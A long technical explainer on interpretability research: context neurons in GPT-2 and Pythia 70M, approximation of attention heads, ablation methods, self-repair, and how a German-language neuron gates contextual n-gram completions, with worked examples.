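Neuron 704, one of the neurons Gibson found, is active on text in Commonwealth English. Its largest positive contributions come from tokens such as " London", " programme" and " favourite", and its largest negative ones come from tokens such as " Seattle", " program" and " favorite". Suppose the model has read ten tokens, "London critics voted the Seattle programme their favourite of the", and the kernel gives weights that rise from 0.06 on the first token to 0.14 on the last. The weights and contributions below are invented.

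| Token | Kernel weight | Contribution | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.06 | +5 | +0.30 |
| Seattle | 0.10 | −4 | −0.40 |
| programme | 0.10 | +6 | +0.60 |
| favourite | 0.12 | +7 | +0.84 |
| the other six | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **+1.34** |

Each token counts for or against British English, with recent tokens weighted slightly more. Here "Seattle" counts against, but the other three tokens outweigh it. With American spelling, "program" and "favorite" might contribute −6 and −7, making the total −1.54. If the neuron's bias and other inputs add up to −1, its input is 0.34 for the British version and −2.54 for the American one. GELU turns −2.54 into an output very close to zero.

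The calculation resembles a standard method of classifying text, called Naive Bayes, which adds up log-likelihood ratios. The ratio for a token is its frequency in British text divided by its frequency in American text. Suppose "London" is 3 times as common in British text, "programme" 20 times and "favourite" 40 times, while "Seattle" is one fifth as common and the other words are equally common in both. If the words are independent, the evidence favours British English by $3 \times 20 \times 40 / 5 = 480$ to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

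$$\ln 3 + \ln 20 + \ln 40 - \ln 5 \approx 6.2$$

A word that is equally common in both kinds of text has a ratio of 1 and adds $\ln 1 = 0$.

In a later post, *positional kernels of attention heads*, Gibson describes the token contributions as allowing a kind of Naive Bayes classification. The heads do something close to this, but they average the evidence from the tokens instead of adding it. Doubling the length of a text while keeping the same mixture of words therefore doubles the total log-likelihood ratio in Naive Bayes, but leaves the neuron's expected input unchanged. The neuron also gives less weight to older tokens, which is useful if the text changes from one kind to another.

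The contributions may also differ from the real log-likelihood ratios. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions, too few for each of the 50,257 tokens to have its own direction, and training adjusts the weights to improve predictions, not to estimate word frequencies. Gibson did not compare the contributions with the real ratios.

Both methods largely ignore word order. Shuffling the ten words would change only their kernel weights. These six heads can therefore pass on a property such as language, topic or style only if it changes which tokens appear in the text. German is an easy case, since "der", "und" and "nicht" are frequent in German and rare in English. Whether an argument is valid would be much harder to detect this way.

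### The neurons this method finds

To find context neurons, Gibson ranked each neuron's contributions by absolute value and kept the neuron if the 20th largest was above 5.0. A neuron that responds strongly to only a few tokens would fail this test. According to the later post, about 100 of the 3,072 neurons passed, and the paper's appendix describes more than 150. Besides Commonwealth English, the neurons include ones for astronomy (508), religion (1710) and program code (1498).

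Probing requires labelled passages of each kind of text, so it can find only the categories a researcher thought to include. This method needs only one calibration text. Neuron 704 was not active on that text, so the method did not need British examples.

The contributions also show that American spellings push the input of neuron 704 down, which a list of strongly activating texts would not reveal. The neuron therefore separates British from American English rather than only detecting British words. Neuron 300 also responds to British text, but its output vector points in the opposite direction to neuron 704's. Gibson suggests that the two may partly cancel, which would keep their combined effect from becoming too large.

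Neuron 821 seems to combine Spanish with names and places associated with it. It has large positive contributions from the Spanish function words " que" and " por", but also from " Mexico", " Juan" and " Barcelona". This may help explain why the French neuron in Pythia is active on French names in English sentences. A name common in French text would count as evidence for French, whatever the language of the sentence.

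To label the neurons, Gibson gave the 50 largest contributions for each one to DeepSeek R1, a language model, and asked it to name the topic, leave out neurons that seemed offensive or full of odd tokens, and note any tokens that did not fit. Neurons that were easy to name therefore had a better chance of appearing in the list, and the names can be wrong. For example, the appendix labels neuron 2585 "Marxist Theory". Its top tokens include " Marx", " capitalist" and " labour", but also " thou", " hast", " Divine" and " Chapter", so it might just as well be a neuron for old-fashioned prose.

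Even an accurate list of top tokens may describe a neuron poorly. Neuron 1621 has large contributions from the years of the two world wars, but also from "Sherman", an American Civil War general. The earlier post suggests the neuron may respond to a combination of "war" and "not the twenty-first century". In that case, the extremes of the list would reveal little about the tokens in the middle, which make up most of any text.

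### How accurate the approximation is

Gibson tested the formula against the model. At each position in a text, Gibson replaced the current token with "the", ran the model, and took the dot product of the six heads' real output with the neuron's input vector, which is the quantity the formula is supposed to predict.

On 1,000 random OpenWebText passages, the median correlation between the predicted and true values was 0.9485 across the context neurons. The median fraction of variance unexplained was 0.1426, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. If the errors were only random scatter around the right line, a correlation of 0.9485 would leave $1 - 0.9485^2 \approx 0.10$ unexplained. The extra 0.04 probably comes from predictions that are consistently too high, too low or on the wrong scale. Gibson reports a small systematic bias for some neurons and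 has no explanation for it.

These figures show roughly what a neuron responds to, but they are not accurate enough to reproduce its exact activations. In the earlier post, which used a cruder version of the method, the predictions for the religion neuron were off by about 0.5 in either direction at individual positions, although they mostly matched when the neuron fired. Gibson points out that these errors may not matter if later layers average over many positions, but would matter if they use the exact values.

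The test also covers only the six heads. It does not show that they are the main reason a neuron fires, since the other heads and the current token contribute too. Showing what later layers do with the neuron's output would require ablation.

### Failures on the Bible and program code

The formula is least reliable on text with an unusual share of stop words, because the calibrated denominators are then wrong. If $D_h$ was 1.0 on the calibration text but is 0.8 on the new text, every token's true contribution through that head is 1.25 times what the formula predicts. Averaging over tokens does not remove this error, because it affects every token in the same direction.

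For text from the Bible, the formula consistently underestimated the input to the religion neuron. The earlier post adds that the Bible has more newline characters than other texts because it consists of verses. This lowers the denominator for head 6 and raises it for head 8, which favours stop words.

Program code has few ordinary stop words, and it produced outlying denominators for heads 6 and 8. In one plot, a Java file also differed from the other texts for head 2. For the astronomy neuron, both test texts had typical stop-word densities, and the approximation worked well.

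These errors come from the approximation, since the model itself always uses the true denominator. Gibson proposes calibrating on code when studying code, or sorting texts into groups with similar denominators and using different constants for each group. Either would probably help, but a researcher would first need to know roughly what kinds of text matter, which weakens the method's main advantage over probing.

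Using "the" as the current token may introduce another error. The earlier post calls this the likely main source of error, because a different current token changes the query and therefore the content terms. The predictions have been tested less thoroughly for other current tokens.

### Rotary positions and later layers

The formula doesn't apply to the German neuron in Pythia 70M, because Pythia represents position differently. Instead of adding a position vector to the embedding, it uses rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate parts of each query and key by an angle proportional to the position. *Momentum Attention* (2026) gives the resulting score, leaving out the scaling factor:

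$$S_{ij} = q_i^{\top} R(j - i) \, k_j$$

Here $R(j-i)$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. Position changes the similarity between the query and key rather than adding a separate term to the score, so the exponential no longer factors into a positional kernel and a content term.

Suppose a query is $(1, 0)$, token A has key $(1, 0)$ and token B has key $(0, 1)$. With no rotation, A scores 1 and B scores 0. At a distance where the key has turned by a quarter circle relative to the query, A scores 0 and B scores 1. The head favours A at one distance and B at another, so no single content term describes its preference. In a preliminary investigation of the Pythia models, Gibson could not rule out behaviour of this kind.

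A rotary model can probably still take broad averages. RoPE rotates different pairs of coordinates at different speeds, and according to the earlier post, a head that relies on the slowest pairs would be nearly insensitive to position. Pythia makes this easier because it rotates only a quarter of the coordinates in each query and key. A head that used only the remaining coordinates would have a perfectly flat kernel, and the argument about stable denominators would apply to it. This doesn't show whether Pythia 70M has such heads or whether they feed the German neuron.

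Larger rotary models seem to attend broadly. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured where the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model with rotary positions, attend, excluding attention sinks, which are tokens that absorb attention without contributing much information. About half of the remaining attention went to the current token and others nearby, but 17.3% went to function words at least 65 tokens back. Nearly half of the heads attended mainly to distant text. Such attention could summarise context, but a head can also look far back to copy a name or find the start of a paragraph.

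No one seems to have published a trace of context detection in a rotary model yet. Research on language neurons still mostly uses activation statistics. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), for example, selects neurons by comparing the full distribution of their activations in each language.

Depth is a second obstacle. Gibson's formula works because the first layer's heads read token embeddings directly, so each token has a fixed contribution. The German neuron is in layer 3, and the heads that feed it read vectors that earlier layers have already changed. The contribution of "die" may therefore depend on the words around it, and an earlier neuron may already have detected that the text is German. A trace would need to follow the evidence through each layer. It could start by ablating the broadly attending heads in layers 0 to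 2 and measuring how far the neuron's activation falls on German text.

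## What the German neuron in Pythia does to predictions

The German neuron that Quirke and colleagues studied is neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M (L3N669). It separated German from English better than any other neuron in the model. To test whether the model uses it, they ablated it and then measured how much of the damage to predictions came through later layers.

### Pinning the neuron to its English average

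When Quirke and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at its average on English parliamentary text, the fully trained model's loss on German text rose by more than 10%. The increase for the French neuron was similar, at 8%, but Gurnee and colleagues set that neuron to zero, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Zero can be quite a different replacement from the English average. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. Suppose a unit has activation $a$ on the text being tested and $a'$ on a matching text of the opposite class, and let $m$ be the midpoint of the two. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

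$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the value from the other class. At a dose of 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the classes.

Suppose the German neuron's activation is 3.0 on German and 0.4 on English (these numbers are invented). The midpoint is 1.7, and pinning the neuron to 0.4 gives a dose of −1. Setting it to zero gives $2 \times 1.7 / (-2.6) \approx -1.3$, so later layers receive a lower value than they normally get even in English. Pinning it to its average over an equal mixture of German and English gives a dose of 0, which removes only half of the difference between the languages. The arithmetic is the same for the pairs of true and false statements that Ahmad and colleagues worked with. If the real English average is close to zero, it makes little difference whether this neuron is set to zero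 or to that average.

### Two routes to the output

L3N669 can affect a prediction in two ways. The direct effect is the change its output vector, multiplied by its activation, makes to the logits after staying in the residual stream until the end of the model. The indirect effect comes through layers 4 and 5, which also read the stream and may change their own outputs in response.

Even in such a small model, the neuron can affect predictions indirectly through many later components. Layers 4 and 5 together have 4,096 neurons, and each layer has eight attention heads (Biderman et al.). The heads in layer 3 can't use the neuron's output because they run in parallel with the MLP.

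The neuron's direct effect is confined to the position where it fires, but its indirect effect can also reach later positions, because attention heads in layers 4 and 5 can read its output at earlier tokens. If the neuron fires on "Kommission", for example, it could indirectly influence a prediction twenty tokens later.

To separate the two effects, Quirke and colleagues used a method from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, who adapted it from causal statistics. Write $G$ for the neuron's normal activation on a German passage and $E$ for its English average. Let $L(u, v)$ be the loss when the neuron's own contribution to the final residual stream uses activation $u$, while layers 4 and 5 have the outputs they would produce if the activation were $v$. Then

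$$\text{total} = L(E, E) - L(G, G)$$
$$\text{direct} = L(E, G) - L(G, G)$$
$$\text{indirect} = L(G, E) - L(G, G)$$

Measuring the total effect only requires an ordinary ablation. The other two each need two runs of the model on the same passage.

To measure the direct effect, the researchers run the model normally and save the activations of every layer after the neuron. They then run it again with the neuron fixed at $E$ and overwrite the later activations with the saved ones. Layers 4 and 5 therefore give the same outputs as in the normal run, so the only difference at the model's output comes from the neuron's own contribution. According to *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads, subtracting the unit's normal output from the final residual stream and adding its ablated output gives the same result.

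For the indirect effect, they do the reverse. They run the model with the neuron pinned to $E$ and save the later activations, then run it again with the neuron free and overwrite the later activations with the saved ones. The neuron contributes to the logits as usual, but layers 4 and 5 have the activations they would have if the neuron were at its English average.

Quirke and colleagues found large increases in loss from both effects in the trained model.

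### A worked example

Suppose a German sentence has two possible next tokens, " nicht", which is correct, and " not", whose logit is always 0. The German neuron's activation is 2.2, compared with an average of 0.2 on English text. Each unit of activation adds 0.25 to the logit of " nicht".

A neuron in layer 5 also takes the German neuron's activation $a$ as input and outputs $\text{ReLU}(a - 1.2)$. Each unit of output adds 1.5 to the logit of " nicht". The layer 5 neuron therefore outputs 1 when the German neuron has its normal value and 0 when the German neuron is pinned. The rest of the model contributes −1.05 to the logit in every case. All these numbers are invented.

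| | German neuron adds | Layer 5 neuron adds | Logit of " nicht" | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 0.55 | 1.50 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Direct route ablated | 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Indirect route ablated | 0.55 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Both ablated | 0.05 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The direct effect raises the loss by 0.16, the indirect effect by 0.66, and the total effect by 1.00. The changes in the logit add up exactly (0.5 and 1.5 make 2.0), but the changes in loss fall short of the total by 0.18, because losing half a logit raises the loss more when the model is already predicting badly. Subtracting the indirect effect from the total would have given a direct effect of 0.34, about twice as much.

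The sizes of the direct and indirect effects depend on what else the researcher has left intact, so a chart that shows both losses is not a breakdown of the 10%.

### Which tokens the neuron boosts directly

The direct effect must work by changing the logits of particular tokens. We can find these tokens with direct logit attribution, which computes $w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t$ for each token $t$. Multiplying this by the neuron's activation gives the change in the token's logit, apart from a rescaling that the model applies just before the unembedding.

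Quirke and colleagues listed the 200 most frequent German tokens and the 200 most frequent English tokens in the parliamentary data, excluding numbers and punctuation. They removed tokens that appeared on both lists, leaving 188 on each. On average, the neuron strongly boosted the German tokens and left the English ones almost unchanged.

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so raising every logit by the same amount would do nothing. Raising the German ones alone shifts probability towards German. Suppose the frequent German tokens together have a probability of 40%, and the neuron raises all of their logits by 0.5. Their new share is

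$$\frac{0.4\,e^{0.5}}{0.4\,e^{0.5} + 0.6} \approx 0.52$$

Boosting the logits of common German tokens equally would help on a German text, because the next token is more likely to be one of them. But it would not change the odds between any two of these tokens. If "der" was twice as likely as "die" before the boost, it would still be twice as likely afterwards.

The boosts surely differ from token to token, and an average over 188 tokens can't show by how much. A large boost to a few very common words might give the same average as a moderate boost to all 188 tokens. The comparison also covers only German and English, so the neuron might boost Dutch tokens too.

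*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) tested whether direct logit attribution matches what happens when the model runs. It examined a few late neurons in GPT-2 that help the model complete a range of years, such as one starting in 1732, with a later year. Unembedding the neurons' outputs gave results that agreed with their direct effects measured by patching, except in magnitude. This suggests that direct logit attribution gets the pattern of boosts right, but the test covers only one narrow task.

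A neuron can also affect predictions without boosting any particular token much. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that work mainly through the rescaling before the unembedding. They lengthen the final vector, so the model divides it by a larger number and the logits move closer together. Ablating such neurons with the scale held fixed sometimes changed the loss by only a small fraction as much as when the scale could vary. L3N669 clearly boosts particular tokens, but some of its influence might also come through this scale, and direct logit attribution would miss it.

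### What patching can miss

If later layers partly make up for an ablated unit, the rise in loss understates what the unit normally contributes. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues gave 1,209 factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the right answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's favoured token, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

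Rushing and Nanda (2024) illustrate the reason for the weakened push with a small calculation in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Suppose an early unit adds $x$ to a logit and a later unit, which reads the early unit's output, subtracts $0.7x$. The early unit's direct effect is $x$, but ablating that unit also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

Splitting the effect would reveal this kind of cancellation. If L3N669 added 0.5 to a German token's logit and a later neuron removed 0.35 of it, ablating L3N669 would lower the logit by only 0.15. The two-run procedure would show a direct drop of 0.5 and an indirect rise of 0.35. In the real model, the indirect effect of the ablation increased loss on German text, so on average the later layers build on the neuron's signal more than they cancel it. Some layers may still cancel part of the signal, which the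 average would not show.

Rushing and Nanda also found that the final rescaling accounts for part of the repair. They ablated individual attention heads in several models, including some from the Pythia family. Removing a head usually shortened the final vector, so the model divided by a smaller number and every remaining logit grew. If $S$ is the scale before the ablation, $S'$ the scale after it and $\Delta D$ the change in the head's direct effect, then

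$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

when nothing else in the model changes. Take a token with a logit of 10, a head that contributed 0.5 of it, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The logit falls by $0.51 - 0.20 = 0.31$ instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale is enough to hide more than a third of the head's contribution.

Across many layers, this rescaling compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head mattered most, though Rushing and Nanda warn against treating the figure as precise. Zeroing the output of a last-layer head in Pythia 160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though no later layer could have compensated. This is another reason to prefer mean ablation to zero ablation. Fixing one neuron at its average activation on English text probably disturbs the scale less than removing a whole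 head, but the effect may not be negligible because Pythia 70M's residual stream has only 512 dimensions.

Self-repair varies so much from token to token that Rushing and Nanda doubt a single mechanism could explain it. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, arguing that a compensating unit opposes the ablated unit's signal all the time, so an ablation removes what it was opposing rather than causing it to react. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they varied the activation of the one or two neurons that contributed most to judging a statement true or false. Of 81 later units, 68 responded roughly in proportion to that activation, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. The evidence is good for the units they tested, but they chose those units because their outputs favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "false", and they studied only this task.

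Pinning L3N669 to one value shows that later layers depend on it, but not whether they respond gradually as its activation falls or stop responding below some threshold. Testing several values between its average activations on German and English text would help distinguish these cases.

Redundancy is harder to detect. If two neurons carry the same information and either is enough, ablating them one at a time may have almost no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows this with attention heads in GPT-2 Small, where eight heads are known backups for three others that copy names. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone identified the backups with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much more important each one became after the three main heads were removed gave an AUC of 0.94.

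This complicates one of Quirke and colleagues' results. At some point in training, 229 neurons in Pythia 70M separated German from English with an F1 above 0.85, but ablating most of them individually had no noticeable effect on the loss. Those that still respond to German in the trained model might be unimportant, or they might be backups that matter only when L3N669 is missing. A simple check would be to pin L3N669, then ablate each of the others. If there are backups, the 10% rise understates how much the model relies on knowing that a text is German.

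### Why a boost to German tokens is not enough

The simplest theory of the German neuron is that it only raises the probability of common German tokens. Researchers call this a unigram boost because it depends on how common each token is, not on the tokens before it. The neuron's direct effect fits this theory well and makes a real difference to the loss.

The neuron's direct contribution is always a multiple of the same vector. If its activation is the same after "Europäische" as after "nicht", it boosts the same tokens by the same amounts, even though different words are likely to follow. Any more specific prediction has to come from other units.

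The loss rose substantially when layers 4 and 5 received the neuron's English average, even though the neuron's own unigram boost stayed in place. The neuron therefore also affects predictions through these later layers. Self-repair does not plausibly explain the increase, because compensation by later layers would tend to make the indirect effect smaller or negative.

The later layers might produce a large indirect effect just by adding to the same unigram boost. On a set of German trigrams, however, Quirke and colleagues traced the rise in loss to the indirect route, although they had selected the trigrams partly for that reason. Their explanation is that later neurons complete particular German word sequences only when L3N669 is active. They describe this as one role of the neuron and are unsure whether the neuron contributes to other circuits.

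## Contextual n-grams: completions that depend on the German neuron

In the abstract of the workshop version of their paper, Quirke and colleagues write that one role of the German neuron is to "unlock" what they call contextual n-grams, which are runs of tokens that the model completes well only when the context neuron is active.

The token pair " die in" illustrates why it could be useful for a completion to depend on the language, because both tokens are words in both English and German. An English sentence about people who "die in" something may well continue with "the". In German, "die" can be a relative pronoun, as in "die Menschen, die in der Stadt leben" ("the people who live in the city"), and "der" is a likely next token. A model that has stored the trigram " die in der" should therefore use it in German text but not in English text. This trigram is only an illustration. Quirke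 and colleagues don't print any of the trigrams in their dataset or name any of the later neurons that complete them.

### What the later neuron computes

At the position of " in" in the German sentence, the residual stream contains the embedding of " in" from the start, and an attention head in an early layer can add information about the previous token, " die". Other heads add evidence that the text is German, L3N669 fires, and the stream after layer 3 includes its output vector. A neuron in layer 4 or 5 can then read all of this at once.

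Call the later neuron's input before the nonlinearity its pre-activation, $z = w \cdot x + b$. The stream $x$ at this position is a sum, which we can write as

$$x = r + n\,u + a\,w_{\text{out}}$$

Here $n$ is 1 if the last two tokens are " die in" and 0 otherwise, $u$ is the vector that signals this pair, $a$ is the activation of L3N669, $w_{\text{out}}$ is its output vector, and $r$ is everything else in the stream. Ignoring the rescaling before the layer, the pre-activation becomes

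$$z = \alpha n + \beta a + c, \qquad \alpha = w \cdot u, \quad \beta = w \cdot w_{\text{out}}, \quad c = w \cdot r + b$$

The weight $\beta$ measures how strongly the German neuron pushes the later neuron towards firing. The constant $c$ acts as a threshold and includes the later neuron's bias and the effect of the rest of the stream, which the example treats as fixed.

Take $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $c = -3$. Let L3N669 have an activation of 2 on German and 0 on English, and let each unit of the later neuron's output add 3 to the logit of " der". With ReLU as the nonlinearity, the four possible cases are:

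| Last two tokens | German neuron | Pre-activation $z$ | Output | Added to logit of " der" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another pair | Off | 0 + 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 | 0 |
| " die in" | Off | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Another pair | On | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| " die in" | On | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only the two inputs together can overcome the threshold. In general, this requires $-c$ to be at least as large as each of $\alpha$ and $\beta a$, but smaller than their sum. If a researcher pins L3N669 to its English value during the German sentence, the model moves from the last row to the second, and the logit of " der" falls by 3.

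Pythia uses GELU rather than ReLU, so the real outputs would be about 0, −0.16, −0.16 and 0.84. A pre-activation of −1 then slightly lowers the logit of " der" instead of leaving it unchanged.

The same arithmetic works with more inputs. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, use the fact that for inputs that are each 0 or 1,

$$\text{ReLU}\big(x_1 + \dots + x_m - (m-1)\big)$$

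is 1 if all $m$ inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With $m = 3$, a neuron could combine " die", " in" and "German" directly, without an earlier unit to detect the pair.

Researchers could look for gated neurons in Pythia 70M by computing $\beta$ for all 4,096 neurons in layers 4 and 5, using only the weights. A neuron with a large positive $\beta$ would be a candidate, although it might respond to German in general rather than to any n-gram. Quirke and colleagues do not report these values.

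### Strict gating, graded gating and simple addition

The table describes a strict AND, in which the trigram has no effect outside German. Two other mechanisms can produce similar ablation results.

One is a graded shift. Suppose $\alpha = 3$, $\beta a = 2$ in German, $c = -2$, and each unit of output adds 1 to the logit of " der". The neuron now fires on " die in" at strength 1 in English text and 3 in German, so it completes the trigram in both languages, but more strongly in German.

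The other is simple addition. One neuron responds to " die in" in any language and adds 2 to the logit of " der". The German neuron, or a later neuron that responds to it, adds 1 to the same logit throughout German text, whatever the last two tokens were.

| Mechanism | Neither | " die in" only | German only | Both | Interaction $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Graded shift | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
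| Simple addition | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

All three give " der" the same boost in the German sentence, and ablating the German neuron lowers that boost in all three. To tell them apart, let $f(n, g)$ be the logit of the completion, with $n$ equal to 1 if the n-gram is present and $g$ equal to 1 if the German neuron is on. The interaction term is

$$I = \big[f(1,1) - f(1,0)\big] - \big[f(0,1) - f(0,0)\big]$$

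The first bracket is the effect of the German neuron after " die in", and the second is its effect on the same completion after other tokens. If the two effects are equal, the contributions of the neuron and the n-gram add, and $I$ is zero. A positive $I$ indicates gating, but determining whether the gating is strict also requires $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$, the effect of the n-gram when the German neuron is off. This is 0 for the strict AND and 1 for the graded shift.

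The interaction comes entirely from the nonlinearity. In the four-case table, the interaction between the pre-activations is $1 - (-1) - (-1) + (-3) = 0$, because $z$ is a sum of its inputs. ReLU sets the three negative values to 0, so the interaction after ReLU is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$.

The choice of scale also matters. Suppose " der" competes with a single other token whose logit is always 0, and the two inputs simply add to the logit of " der". The loss on " der" is 0.69 with neither input, 0.13 with " die in" only, 0.31 with German only, and 0.05 with both. The same formula applied to these losses gives about 0.30 rather than 0, even though the logits add exactly. A test for gating should therefore use logits, or better still the difference between two logits, though the rescaling before the unembedding can still create a small interaction.

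Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that fire on a compound such as "prime factors" but not on "prime" before another word or "factors" after another word. For each of 21 compounds, they found many individual neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. With contextual n-grams, such a neuron's activation might also depend on the language of the text.

### Longer n-grams, skip-trigrams and induction

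An ordinary n-gram model predicts each token from only the $n-1$ tokens before it. In a contextual trigram, the prediction depends on the last two tokens and also on whether the text as a whole is German.

A model could in principle use longer n-grams instead, since the extra tokens would usually reveal the language, but it would have to store each sequence separately. Twenty tokens drawn from a list of only 100 words can form $10^{40}$ sequences, whereas L3N669 reduces each one to a single number. Still, real models learn some longer sequences. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that models fit n-grams of increasing length as training proceeds. If a model completes " die in" correctly in a real sentence, it may be using the words before " die" rather than the language.

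In a skip-trigram, one particular earlier token, at almost any distance, combines with the current token to predict the next. For example, "neither" early in a sentence and "hot" as the current token could make "nor" more likely. Attention heads can implement skip-trigrams without MLP neurons. The German neuron's activation, by contrast, does not depend on any one earlier word.

A contextual n-gram is stored in the model's weights, unlike the sequences that induction heads complete from the prompt. These attention heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If a speech has already mentioned "Herr Schulz", an induction head can complete the name the next time "Herr" appears, even if the name never occurred in the training data. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies how models pick up n-gram statistics from the prompt.

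The distinction matters for parliamentary speeches, which repeat names and stock phrases. If a model completes a phrase better because the phrase appeared earlier in the same speech, this is little evidence of contextual n-grams. Quirke and colleagues therefore had to test their trigrams outside the speeches.

### How Quirke and colleagues chose the trigrams

Quirke and colleagues started from German parliamentary text and looked for places where pinning L3N669 to its English average raised the loss substantially through the indirect route. They kept trigrams that met three conditions:

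- The total rise in loss was large.
- The loss was low when the German neuron worked normally.
- The indirect rise was larger than the direct rise.

The low normal loss ensures that the model has learned the completion. A large rise in loss on a token that the model already predicts badly would be hard to interpret. Comparing indirect and direct effects removes cases where L3N669 mainly boosts the completion directly, as it does for frequent German tokens.

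They then tested each candidate trigram in isolation by appending it to 20 random tokens from the 100 most frequent German tokens. These prompts are not sentences, but they contain plenty of evidence that the language is German. Candidates that failed this test were dropped, and the paper's trigram results cover 189 trigrams.

The random prompts rule out some alternative explanations. They don't contain any sentence that might give the answer away, or any longer phrase that the model might have memorised. Induction is also very unlikely to help, because the trigram's second token would have to appear earlier in the prompt, followed immediately by the third. Even if both were among the 100 frequent tokens, the chance of this in 20 independent draws is at most about $19 \times (1/100)^2$, or 0.2%.

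The check with random prompts does not show that a trigram needs all its tokens. If the second token alone predicts the third, as can happen inside a long word, the model would complete the sequence equally well after any first token. Replacing the first token would test for this.

Random prompts are also unusual German. A neuron that responds to word frequencies would probably fire on them, because frequent words are the strongest evidence for the language. A neuron that also depends on grammar might fire less, so a trigram that depends on that neuron could fail the test. Quirke and colleagues may therefore have missed some real contextual n-grams.

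### What ablating the neuron does to the trigrams

In the fully trained model, pinning L3N669 to its English average raised the loss on the trigrams by more than 100%. On German text in general, the same ablation raised it by a little over 10%. (The dependence is almost absent early in training and grows slowly afterwards.)

The rise on the trigrams came through the indirect route, which the selection had favoured. Splitting the effect therefore confirms that the selection worked, but adds little independent evidence about how the model usually predicts German text.

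A doubled loss is also a smaller effect than it sounds. The loss is the negative log of the correct token's probability, so doubling it squares that probability: 0.9 would fall to 0.81, and 0.6 to 0.36. For starting probabilities between 0.5 and 1, this is equivalent to lowering the correct token's logit by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 relative to the alternatives.

This fits a graded shift better than a strict AND. In the earlier example with one competing token, losing a strict AND would raise the loss on " der" from 0.05 to 0.69, about fourteen times its normal value. If the loss actually rises by not much more than 100%, the model can still complete a typical trigram in the dataset reasonably well without L3N669.

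That doesn't prove that individual later neurons respond gradually. Other neurons may also signal that the text is German, so pinning L3N669 might not turn the signal off completely. The model may also have another way to complete the trigram that works in any language. Either would leave some of the completion intact even if one later neuron were a perfect AND.

Simple addition could also produce a rise this large. In the same example, removing a general boost of 1 from the logit of " der" raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.13, about 160%. The direct route cannot explain the rise, but a neuron in layer 5 might respond to L3N669's output by boosting many common German words after any pair of tokens. The whole effect would then be indirect, even though nothing gates the trigram.

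The 2 × 2 comparison would settle this. Quirke and colleagues measured the loss with the trigram present, both with L3N669 normal and with it pinned, which corresponds to $f(1,1)$ and $f(1,0)$ in losses rather than logits. They do not report the completion's logit when two other tokens precede it, which is needed for $f(0,1)$ and $f(0,0)$. This would be easy to test with their random prompts. One could keep the 20 random tokens, replace the trigram's first two tokens with others, and measure how much the completion's logit falls when L3N669 is pinned.

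Ablation alone cannot show whether L3N669 is sufficient for the trigram completion. The reverse experiment would test this by placing " die in" in English text and setting the neuron to its usual German value. If the neuron is sufficient, " der" should become more likely. If that did not happen, the later layers would presumably need other signs of German as well.

### Which units complete the trigrams

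Quirke and colleagues attribute the completions to late-layer neurons, but they note that the contextual n-grams are not aligned with the neuron basis, so no single neuron represents a particular trigram. The four-case example is therefore a simplified model of what several neurons do together.

This is not surprising, given how many neurons the alternative would need. Svete and Cotterell's construction reproduces an n-gram model exactly, but it uses one neuron for each possible history. For trigrams, that means 2.5 billion neurons, one for each possible bigram, while a layer of Pythia 70M has 2,048.

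A small network can compute many ANDs without giving each its own neuron. In a scheme from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), each neuron reads a random subset of on/off features with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1. Its output is therefore zero unless at least two of its features are active. The next layer checks whether features A and B are both active by averaging the outputs of the neurons that read both.

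Let A be " die in" and B be German. If only these two features are active, every neuron in the average outputs 1. If only German is active, they all output 0. If German is active along with an unrelated feature C, the neurons that happen to read C as well output 1, so the average is the fraction that read C. If each neuron reads a tenth of all features, this false signal is about 0.1, compared with 1 for a true match.

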